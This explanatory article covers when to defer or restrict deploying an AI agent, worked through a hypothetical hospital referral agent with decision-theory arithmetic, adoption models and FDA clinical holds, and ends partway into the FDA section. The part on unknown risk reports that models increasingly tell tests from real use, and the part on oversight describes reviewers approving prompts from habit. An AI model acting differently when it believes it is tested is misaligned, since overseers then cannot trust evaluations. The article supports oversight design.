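# Deployment deferral criteria: when to delay an AI system or restrict its autonomy

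## What it means to defer or restrict an AI deployment

A deployment deferral criterion is a rule that keeps an AI system out of use, or limits it to part of the work, until a condition is met. The condition is usually something that someone must show about the system or the people supervising it. Hospitals, banks, government agencies and AI developers all make decisions of this kind, whether or not they use the term. These decisions have become harder with AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can carry out a task over many steps and change records, send messages or spend money along the way. A person normally had to act on a text-only system's output before it had any effect, but an agent can act directly, so institutions have to decide whether to keep a person involved at that point.

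A hypothetical hospital group with six sites has spent three months running an agent that reads referral letters, books appointments, orders routine follow-up tests and updates patient records. A clerk approves every step, but management now wants to drop the approvals. At full volume the agent would take about 4,000 actions a day, and the group has four clerks who can each carefully check perhaps 150 a day.

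### Four possible answers

The group can deploy the agent as management asks, for all the tasks and at all six sites, with no approvals required. It can keep the start date but restrict what the agent may do, for example by limiting it to bookings, one site, or 600 actions a day. It can defer, which leaves the plan intact but delays the start until a stated condition is met. It can also refuse to deploy the agent.

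Deferring a deployment and refusing it both keep the system from going live, but the project team knows what evidence would reopen a deferred decision, while there is no point in collecting evidence after a refusal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which deals with AI systems slipping out of human control, lists direct control of nuclear weapons as a use to reject regardless of benefits and safeguards. A hospital might likewise refuse to let an AI system choose who gets the last intensive-care bed.

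Companies now usually restrict AI agents rather than delay deploying them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), drawing on accounts from insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, reports that companies mostly use agents for internal work that staff or software can check, or have them follow a tight script with customers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator IMDA, gives the example of the Singapore bank OCBC, where agents draft memos on the source of private clients' wealth. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and staff validate the results. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 controlled which data and tools an agent could reach, 8 narrowed the tools or how they could be used, 5 scaled down the agent's goals, and 3 cut the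 agent off when a task ran over time or budget. Some official advice is stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four allied countries, advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

An institution can also let an AI system handle some tasks alone, restrict it on others, and defer the rest. The software company Dayos, another of IMDA's cases, scored every type of internal IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer signs off on the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases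 of live software. Dayos plans to reconsider these as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use, so this is a deferral. It is a loose one because the company names kinds of safeguard, such as real-time anomaly detection, but no test they must pass.

### What the terms mean

*Deployment* means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the organisation. The hospital's trial was already a deployment, because the agent booked real appointments for real patients. The clerks' approvals made it a restricted deployment.

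*Autonomy* is how much the system may do without a person approving or checking each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so the same agent can run at any of the five levels. Showing that an agent is capable enough therefore does not by itself settle whether people should stop approving its actions.

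Autonomy is also separate from reach. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended all day and do very little damage. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the designer decides whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. For example, the hospital can move a wrongly booked appointment, but it cannot unsend a letter wrongly telling a patient that a scan was clear.

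*Exposure* is the number of tasks, actions or hours over which the system could fail. An agent that takes 4,000 actions a day would take a million in 250 working days, so even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean about ten failures a year.

*Tail risk* is the risk from outcomes that are rare but very severe. It includes the agent cancelling every urgent cancer referral at all six sites because a supplier changed the format of a priority code, but not a patient turning up at the wrong hour. As Reid and colleagues point out, many copies of one agent share one specification, so a single flaw can repeat identically across all of them. How severe an outcome has to be depends on the organization. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its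 examples of catastrophe, but the threshold for a hospital is much lower.

Reid and colleagues define *oversight* as keeping agent activity visible enough that the responsible people can interpret it and intervene. By this definition, a clerk who can read the log but cannot stop a test order is not overseeing the agent. *Oversight capacity* is the amount of activity that reviewers can check properly in a given time, here 600 actions a day.

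### A risk that is too high and a risk nobody can estimate

Suppose the trial had shown the agent filing 3 in every 100 urgent referrals as routine. The group would know that the risk was too high, and it would have to fix the fault or drop the task. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the general procedure, which other industries have used for decades. A company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and compares the estimate with a limit set beforehand. If it is above the limit, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. In American aviation, for example, the limit for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

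Now suppose that the trial covered 500 urgent referrals and the agent got every one right. That is encouraging, but 500 referrals are too few to show whether the agent misfiles one in 1,000 or one in a million. Even at the higher rate, it would get through 500 without a mistake about 61% of the time. If the group handles 50,000 urgent referrals a year, the higher rate would mean 50 misfiled referrals a year and the lower rate one every twenty years.

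A risk threshold doesn't help here, because there is no usable estimate to compare with it. Without an estimate, people tend to rely on assumptions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn against the convenient assumption that a failure nobody found won't happen, because risks that testers did not find may still be high. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for advanced AI too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommend that companies rely mainly on measured capabilities for now.

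Deployment criteria need a separate rule for cases where nobody knows how large the risk is. These cases also call for different remedies from those where the risk is known to be too high. When a risk is known to be too high, more testing of the same system mostly confirms it, so the group works on fixing the system. When the risk is unknown, the group can gather more information or limit the deployment enough that the size of the risk matters less.

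In 2025, Bengio and colleagues write, several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. Ordinary companies do something similar, less formally. Reid and colleagues found that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour that they "cannot characterise or guarantee". Companies usually get round this by narrowing the agent's actions until a traditional assessment fits, which is sensible but leaves mainly narrow, procedural tasks. Where there is no written rule, much must depend on how nervous the particular assessor is.

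Someone on the hospital's board will fairly object that nobody ever bounded the clerks' error rate either. Part of the answer is to treat the agent more like a new employee, as Reid and colleagues suggest, and let evidence accumulate on the job. But clerks work at human speed and mostly make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague usually has time to notice, whereas the agent could make the same mistake 4,000 times in a morning. The hospital also can't discipline the agent or hold it answerable for what it does, as it can a clerk.

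### The two triggers and how they interact

A trigger is a finding, or the lack of one, that puts a deferral or restriction into effect. The hospital has two possible triggers.

One reason to defer or restrict a deployment is that *nobody can bound the worst outcomes*. To bound them, the group must show, with stated confidence, that the probability of failure is no higher than some figure, and that figure must be low enough for the planned exposure. Alternatively, it can show that even the worst failure would be small because the agent lacks the permissions to do anything worse. The group has neither kind of evidence for urgent referrals.

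The other is that *supervision cannot grow with use*, because the number of careful clerks can't double overnight as the agent's output can. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Adding more approval prompts may not help, because people stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt just to keep the agent moving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have named this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

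Each condition can partly make up for the other, and a little arithmetic shows how far. Let *p* be the chance that an action contains a harmful error, *n* the number of actions a day, *K* the number that clerks can check before they take effect, and *c* the share of harmful errors that a careful check catches. If *n* is at least *K* and the clerks check actions at random, the expected number of harmful errors that get through each day is

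*p* × (*n* − *cK*).

If the clerks catch 95% of harmful errors and volume is capped at 600 actions a day, they can check every action, and only 5% of harmful errors get through, whatever *p* is. This is how good oversight can make an unbounded error rate tolerable. Even an agent that was always wrong would do harm at most 30 times a day, and in practice the clerks would shut it down within the hour. With the same four clerks, about 86% of harmful errors get through at 4,000 actions a day, and about 93% at 8,000. At those volumes, the amount of harm depends almost entirely on *p*, which the group does not know.

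The calculation overstates the benefit of oversight because it holds *c* fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is clicking from habit and approves the malicious one too, so more oversight produces the worse result. Tail risk also depends specifically on the catch rate for rare, severe errors, which a clerk gets very little practice at spotting.

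Checking only the risky actions is an improvement, and Reid and colleagues recommend it, but someone has to identify those actions first. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

If an action is easy to reverse and its worst result is small, people can check it afterwards instead of keeping pace with the agent. Dayos relies on this for password resets. The hospital could do the same for ordinary bookings, provided the agent can't cancel anything. With urgent referrals at full volume, the group can neither limit the damage from errors nor catch them in time.

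### Where the idea came from

AI developers began making conditional commitments of this sort in 2023. By Anthropic's account, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, first suggested what became responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first from a major AI company on 19 September that year. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company will pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from the AI evaluation group METR, explained that such a policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying until those protections improve. METR supported the idea but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In the UK government's *Frontier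 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to set limits for severe risk and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay within them. Bengio and colleagues, who call these if-then commitments, count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

### The order of the questions

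The hospital group faces the same kind of conditional decision as a developer considering whether to pause a frontier model, though it doesn't develop models itself. The order of its questions matters because most of them can't be answered until the one before is settled.

1. What exactly would the agent do, with which permissions, at which sites and at what volume? Without this nobody can state the exposure.
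2. Does the plan include anything that the group would never hand over, whatever the evidence? That part gets a refusal now, before anyone pays to test it.
3. For the rest, can anyone bound the worst outcomes at the planned volume?
4. Can reviewers catch serious errors before they do harm, at the planned volume and at next year's?
5. Where an answer is no, does a smaller version pass? A task with no bound may still be acceptable if clerks see every action first and the volume fits the clerks. A task that outruns the clerks may be acceptable if its worst failure is small and reversible.
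6. For whatever still fails, what finding would change the answer, who has to produce it, and who decides whether it is good enough? If nobody can name such a finding, the group is refusing and should put that in writing.

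## Why hold back when the odds are unknown

A common way to choose between deploying an AI system and restricting it is to compare expected values. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and recommends the option with the larger total. This works even for rare outcomes, provided the analyst has a probability and a value for each. The hospital group has neither for the referral agent's worst failures, but somebody will usually supply both anyway because the total can't be calculated without them.

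### A two-year example

A simplified version of the hospital's choice covers two years and measures everything, including harm to patients, in units of $100,000. Full deployment yields 10 units a year. Restricted use yields 2 units a year and, for simplicity, carries no risk of disaster. The agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each year of full deployment carries a 1.5% chance of losing 1,000 units ($100 million). The second year is not discounted.

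A dangerous agent causes an average loss of 15 a year (1.5% of 1,000), so deploying it for a year is worth 10 − 15 = −5. Deploying a safe one for a year is worth 10. If the agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a year of deployment is worth 2.5 on average, slightly more than the 2 from restricted use. The table compares four plans, two of which let the group find out after the first year whether the agent is dangerous.

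| Plan | Value if the loss is 1,000 | Value if the loss is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully in both years | 5 | −10 |
| Restrict in both years | 4 | 4 |
| Restrict for a year, learn the truth, then choose | 8 | 8 |
| Deploy fully for a year, learn the truth, then choose | 8.5 | 1 |

Once the group knows whether the agent is safe, it deploys a safe one, which is worth 10, or restricts a dangerous one, which is worth 2, so the second year is worth 6 on average. Over both years, restricting first gives 2 + 6 = 8 and deploying first gives 2.5 + 6 = 8.5.

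Deploying first comes out half a unit ahead if the loss is 1,000 and seven units behind if it is 2,000. The two plans break even if the loss is about 1,067, if the yearly chance is 1.6% instead of 1.5%, or if the probability that the agent is dangerous is 53% instead of 50%. It would take tens of thousands of years of operation to tell a yearly chance of 1.5% from one of 1.6%. A manager who wants to deploy and a colleague who doesn't can therefore each do a competent calculation that supports their own position.

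Defenders of expected value reasonably reply that every choice implies some view of the odds, so a group that restricts the agent is acting as if the chance of danger were above 53%, and it is better to state that figure openly. This is a useful check on a decision already made, because a board can ask whether it really believes what its choice implies. But it gives the board no evidence about whether the chance of danger is above or below 53%, which was the original difficulty.

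### What waiting is worth

Plans that include learning do better than plans that don't, at least when the loss is 1,000. Economists worked out why in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural areas that a developer could destroy but nobody could restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often. This holds even if the planners aren't risk-averse and care only about the average result.

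A planner who waits can act on what they learn in the meantime. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. Waiting a period and then keeping the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 either way. A planner who has waited can choose the better option in either case, which is no longer possible if the forest was cleared at the start.

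Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the original model and gave the extra value of waiting a precise definition:

quasi-option value = (value of waiting, if the truth will be known before the next choice) − (value of waiting, if it won't).

In the hospital example, suppose full deployment can't be undone because the clerks have left and nobody remembers the old procedure. Deploying is then worth 5 whatever the group learns afterwards. Waiting a year and then choosing without new information is worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, so a manager who ignores learning deploys. But if the year will reveal the truth, waiting is worth 8. The quasi-option value is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, more than enough to change the decision. Fisher and Hanemann treat it as a tax that a planner who ignores learning should charge against immediate development. If the analysis already includes the chance to learn,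 as the table above does, adding the tax would count the same benefit twice.

This argument for delay depends on the harm being hard to reverse and on the hospital learning something while it waits. If the hospital can withdraw the agent cleanly and will learn the truth whether it deploys or waits, deploying first is again the better choice, at 8.5 to 8. If it would learn nothing from a year of waiting, waiting is worth 4.5 and deploying 5. The OECD chapter likewise states that delay gains nothing where nobody can resolve the ignorance. A deferral therefore has to name the finding that would end it.

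People who want to deploy will also point out that delay harms people. Each year of restriction gives up 8 if the agent turns out to be safe, and for a hospital part of that 8 may be cancers found months later than they could have been. Those patients won't appear in any incident report about the agent, so a review that counts only incidents will underestimate the harm from waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule for an irreversible investment: go ahead only when deferring would lose more than the information from waiting is worth. In the example, deferring for a year loses 0.5 (2 instead of 2.5) and the information is worth 3.5, so the group should wait. But if full deployment yielded 14 a year instead of 10, deploying irreversibly at once would be worth 13 and waiting only 10. The break-even yield is 12. For Arrow and Fisher too,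 irreversibility only reduces the benefits of going ahead, and the planner still has to weigh what remains against the costs.

Delay can also be irreversible. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science may avoid wasting money but allow more warming in the meantime. A hospital whose backlog grows every month is in a similar position. It is also unclear whether option value is usually large. The few studies that measured it for tropical forests, including one in Costa Rica, found that it mattered less than getting the forest's ordinary value right. For the hospital, that would mean measuring what the agent saves before debating the value of waiting.

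### Rules that need no single probability

Because the group doesn't know the odds, it might prefer a decision rule that works without them, or at least without a single exact figure. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules.

Gilboa and Schmeidler set out the best known of these, *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989. The decision-maker starts with a set *C* of probability assignments, every one of which seems admissible, and scores each plan *f* by its expected value under the least favourable member of the set:

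*J*(*f*) = min { expected value of *u*(*f*) under *P*, for all *P* in *C* }.

Here *u* is the value of an outcome and *P* is one assignment of probabilities. The decision-maker picks the plan with the highest *J*. The formula follows from a few assumptions about sensible preferences. The distinctive one is a dislike of uncertainty, which means that if someone finds two plans equally good, they must find a mixture of the two at least as good as either, because the mixture hedges against not knowing the odds.

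If the hospital board thinks the chance of danger is between 30% and 70%, every plan that might deploy the agent does worst at 70%. At that figure, with a loss of 1,000, deploying in both years scores −1, restricting in both years 4, deploying first and then choosing 3.9, and restricting first and then choosing 6.4, so restricting first wins. It would lose if the board's range were only 40% to 50%, so the rule doesn't always favour caution. The board still has to choose the range, and the result here depends on whether the top of that range is above 53%.

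If the board treats every probability of danger from 0 to 100% as possible, the worst case under the maxmin rule is an agent that is certain to be dangerous. Restricting first and then choosing scores 4, the same as restricting in both years, because the chance to discover that the agent is safe adds nothing in a case where it isn't. Learning can't hurt here, so common sense favors restricting first and then choosing, but the rule ranks the two equally. Bouglet and Vergnaud (2000), in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*, found more generally that maxmin doesn't necessarily lead to more flexible decisions than expected utility, so people who choose it as a cautious way to keep options open may be disappointed.

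*Minimax regret* handles this better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines the regret of an action as how far it falls short of the best available action, given the true state of the world. Writing *w*(*c*, *s*) for the value of action *c* in state *s*:

regret of *c* in *s* = max over all *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*).

The decision-maker finds the largest regret that each action could have in any state, and picks the action for which that figure is smallest. In the example the best plan is worth 20 if the agent is safe and 4 if it is dangerous, which gives these regrets:

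| Plan | Agent is safe | Dangerous, loss of 1,000 | Dangerous, loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully in both years | 0 | 14 | 44 |
| Restrict in both years | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict, learn, then choose | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy, learn, then choose | 0 | 7 | 22 |

Minimizing the largest regret takes into account the benefits lost to delay, which maxmin ignores. Restricting forever has a regret of 16, because the group might be holding back a perfectly good agent. Restricting only until the group has learned more halves that. The rule doesn't need odds, but it does need the size of the worst possible loss. If the worst loss the board will consider is 1,000, deploying first is better, with a largest regret of 7 against 8 for restricting first. If the board also considers a loss of 2,000, restricting first is better, with a largest regret of 8 against 22. The better choice changes at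 a loss of about 1,067, the same point at which it changed under expected value with even odds.

So the answer depends on who writes the list, a problem that has also come up in climate economics. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes how Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy by supposing that one of six prominent climate models was correct. According to the paper, nothing justifies that supposition, because many other models exist, each with its own forecasts. A hospital's list of ways an agent could fail will be much less thorough than six climate models.

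### Precaution for catastrophes only

The precautionary principle entered international treaties in the 1980s. Under the Rio Declaration's version, quoted in Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), governments facing threats of serious and irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection. This rule is modest because it removes one excuse for inaction but leaves open how much to do. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe.

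The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. At the hospital, an unproven agent might misfile cancer referrals, so the principle forbids deploying it. But the four overworked clerks might also misfile or delay referrals, and nobody has proved them safe, so the principle also forbids carrying on as before. In practice, people get an answer from the principle only by considering one of the two risks, usually the newer one.

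Sunstein's alternative was to keep precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, while still counting what the precaution costs and what new risks it creates. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), had a similar aim and drew on conditions that John Rawls had laid down for planning around the worst case. Gardiner would have people choose the option with the best worst outcome only if four things are true:

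1. They have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A group like the hospital can apply these ideas in two steps. It first rules out every plan whose worst realistic outcome is a loss greater than *K*, the line between a bad year and a catastrophe. It then chooses the remaining plan with the highest expected value.

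If the group sets *K* at 500, perhaps the loss that would force it to close sites, the rule excludes both plans that start with full deployment. It still allows restricting first, which deploys the agent only after learning that it is safe, and which beats permanent restriction by 8 to 4. The result is the same whether the loss is 1,000, 2,000 or 50,000. This is the rule's advantage over the others, since the group can often tell that a loss would be ruinous without knowing how large it would be. But if the loss is really 1,000, the group gives up 0.5 in this example by following the rule. It would give up 4.5 if full deployment yielded 14 a year, and the board should know that before it adopts the rule.

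The hospital might fail Gardiner's second condition. A hospital can do without the gains from an agent that drafts marketing copy, but it is hard to say that anyone cares little about earlier cancer diagnoses. The fourth condition is also hard to apply. People can imagine a disaster for almost any system, and dismissing the silly scenarios means judging them very improbable, so the condition still requires some estimate of probability, though a rougher one than the others need. Deciding that a changed priority code could realistically cancel every urgent referral is much easier than deciding whether it would happen 1.5% or 1.6% of the time.

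If restriction could also end in catastrophe, the rule excludes every plan, and the group has to go back to comparing the size and likelihood of the possible harms as best it can, perhaps by regret. Sunstein's objection still applies in such cases. For most AI deployments, however, the status quo has known, ordinary drawbacks, so the narrow rule works.

### Losses without a known ceiling

The hospital would know less about the possible loss than the example assumed by treating it as a single number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when people have little experience of extreme outcomes, the worst of them can dominate the calculation.

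Nobody knows how widely outcomes vary, and people can only estimate it from limited data. Allowing for the error in that estimate gives extreme outcomes more weight than any single well-understood distribution would. The resulting distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets bigger. If the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, each step into the tail adds at least as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. In it, the harm grows without limit because people value each remaining dollar more and more as their consumption approaches zero.

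A standard fat-tailed formula shows what this would do to the hospital. Let the loss be at least 1,000, and let the probability that it exceeds *x* be

(1,000 / *x*)^*a*.

A smaller *a* means a fatter tail. For any *a* above 1, the average loss is 1,000 × *a* / (*a* − 1). It is 2,000 when *a* = 2, as in the right-hand column of the first table, where deploying first falls to 1. It is 11,000 when *a* = 1.1. The average is infinite when *a* is 1 or below, and no yield from the agent could then justify even a day of full deployment. The hospital could estimate *a* only from a record of large losses, which it hopes never to have.

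William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known model of climate costs and benefits, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted that analysts should take care over the shape of the tail but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and the harm must rise without limit. If either condition fails, the result is finite. Taken at face value, the theorem also implies that a society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce any such risk, however tiny, and no society does this or should.

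Nordhaus is surely right that a hospital's losses are finite, since it has a finite number of patients and finite assets. But the average loss can still be too high to justify deploying. If *a* = 1 and no loss can exceed 10,000 ($1 billion), the average loss is about 3,300. With a ceiling ten times as high, it is about 5,600. Both are far above 1,067, the point at which deploying stops being worthwhile, and the average depends heavily on the ceiling chosen. For someone running an institution, the most useful point in this exchange is that they can partly set that ceiling. If the agent's permissions really held any loss to $100 million, the average would fall to 1,000, even if no one learned anything more about the tail.

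### Learning by waiting or by deploying

The case for restricting first has so far rested on the assumption that a year of restricted operation would reveal whether the agent is dangerous. Two recent economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite recommendations because they differ on this assumption.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If it has, the disaster arrives at a random moment, and some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. While nothing happens people grow more confident, so that their belief *m* that a disaster is coming falls at the rate

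*r* × *m* × (1 − *m*),

where *r* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there was going to be one. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from being trapped. When the two technologies start out equally good, as in their main illustration, there is no immediate gain, so no sector should switch on the first day. Sectors with small potential damage go first and the dangerous ones last.

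That illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average, with damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being trapped. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its usefulness, and because most of its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay barely reduces them.

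Those figures illustrate a mechanism, and nobody should use them as a timetable. The paper stresses how uncertain the values are. The claim that short delays do little harm also applies less well to a hospital than to a whole economy, because economic growth in 2060 does not help a patient whose tumour goes undetected this spring.

Another of their results travels better. Firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. If the hospital group would pay only 400 of the 1,000 loss, and patients and insurers the rest, then a year of deploying a dangerous agent costs the group 6 on average and still leaves it with 4. That beats the 2 from restricted use, so the group would gain by running the agent even after learning that it was dangerous. (Whether one institution's restraint lowers the total risk, if its rivals carry on, is a separate question.)

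Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model people learn about harm as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own model, which has two periods, harm comes to light only through use. If a technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals *x*, the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it. If no harm shows up, the belief *m* that the technology is harmful falls to

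*m*(1 − *x*) / [*m*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *m*].

At *x* = 0 that is just *m*, so a planner who waits learns nothing. At *x* = 1 it is zero, because full use would have exposed any harm. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of full use and *d* the yearly damage if the technology is harmful. Leaving out discounting, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile, if it can be reversed, whenever

*b* − *md* + (1 − *m*)*b* > 0.

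The last term is the payoff from learning, a second year of benefits if the technology proves harmless. The hospital example fits this formula, with *b* = 8 (the extra yield over restricted use), *d* = 15 and *m* = 0.5. If the group can learn nothing, it should stop deploying once the chance of danger passes 53%. If it can learn only by deploying, it should deploy for a year at any chance up to 70%. A moderately pessimistic board would then deploy the agent to find out whether it is dangerous, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

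Reversibility also matters. The next table gives Gans's comparison with a planner who can't learn. "Optimistic" means the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

| How people learn of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, often faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab, with time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

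The dispute is therefore about whether people can learn of a harm before a system is widely adopted, and the answer depends on the kind of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they list learning from early adoption as a subject for later work. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. Such tests work badly when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial in one classroom won't show what happens once every pupil has a chatbot and every teacher has changed the homework. Similarly, a laboratory test wouldn't show the hospital what its doctors will stop checking after a year with the agent.

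Economists had the same debate about land in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out what lies off the California coast. But they thought such cases unusual, since a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier showed that the argument for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. His example was the release of genetically modified organisms.

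However, both models overestimate how much the hospital would learn about the rare disasters that worry it. Even if the agent is dangerous, there is a 98.5% chance that a year of full deployment passes without the big loss. After such a year, a board that started at 50% and watched for nothing else should lower its estimate of danger only to 49.6%. Ten quiet years would bring it to about 46%. The 8.5 in the first table was calculated by assuming that a year of deployment reveals whether the agent is dangerous, but the absence of disaster alone reveals very little. Waiting has the same weakness if nothing is done to learn more in the meantime.

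We can learn about rare disasters only from more frequent events, such as near misses, odd behaviour or small errors of the same type. It therefore matters how much deployment it takes to produce those signs. Fisher and Hanemann argued more generally that the case for developing in order to learn depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. Suppose that using the agent for 5% of the work revealed as much as using it for all of it, and that the loss was 2,000 at full scale and shrank in proportion to the agent's share of the work. Then a year's pilot followed by a choice would be worth 7.65, against 1 for starting at full scale. If information instead grows in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, and the group can't undo what it has deployed, the best first-year share in his model is about 57% for a loss of 1,000.

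In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans argued for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. His policy advice differs less from Acemoglu and Lensman's than his model does from theirs, since they would also let low-damage sectors adopt AI first. They disagree about high-damage uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman would delay until the risk of disaster is low enough.

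Each time a clerk rejects an action the agent proposed, the hospital learns from a near miss on a real referral. For mistakes that a clerk would recognise, it may learn almost as much from a year of restricted deployment as from a year of full deployment. It will learn much less about failures that appear only at 4,000 actions a day, or only once staff have stopped checking the agent's work.

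## Deferral rules in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and driverless cars

Other industries had to decide how far to trust systems with unknown failures long before AI agents existed. Their rules specify what stops or limits an activity, who decides, what may continue in the meantime, and what ends the restriction. The rules differ by industry, and the hospital group could borrow several of them.

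### Clinical holds on drug trials

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its data on the drug and its plan for the trial. The company may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way.

As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the FDA five grounds for putting on hold a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people. The FDA can do so if the trial would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the application doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks. The other grounds are unqualified investigators, misleading or incomplete briefing material, and, in most trials for life-threatening diseases, excluding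 patients because they could have children. For later trials, the FDA can also order a hold if the design clearly can't meet the trial's objectives.

The missing-information ground fits the hospital's trouble with urgent referrals. An FDA reviewer who relies on it has to show what information is missing, but doesn't have to argue that the drug is dangerous or estimate how dangerous it might be. The company could have known in advance what was required, because another part of the regulations lists what an application must contain. An assessor who blocks an AI agent because its behaviour seems unpredictable gives the project team much less guidance.

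The FDA can also put a trial on hold if it lacks a proper comparison group, or is otherwise loosely designed, and there is reasonable evidence that it is drawing patients away from a better trial. A hospital group would have a similar problem if it let five sites start using an AI agent informally while the sixth tried to run a careful comparison.

The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, decides whether to impose a hold and can order it by telephone. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to resolve the matter with the company. The FDA has 30 days to explain the hold in writing, so an official who sees a danger can stop a trial the same day and provide the explanation later.

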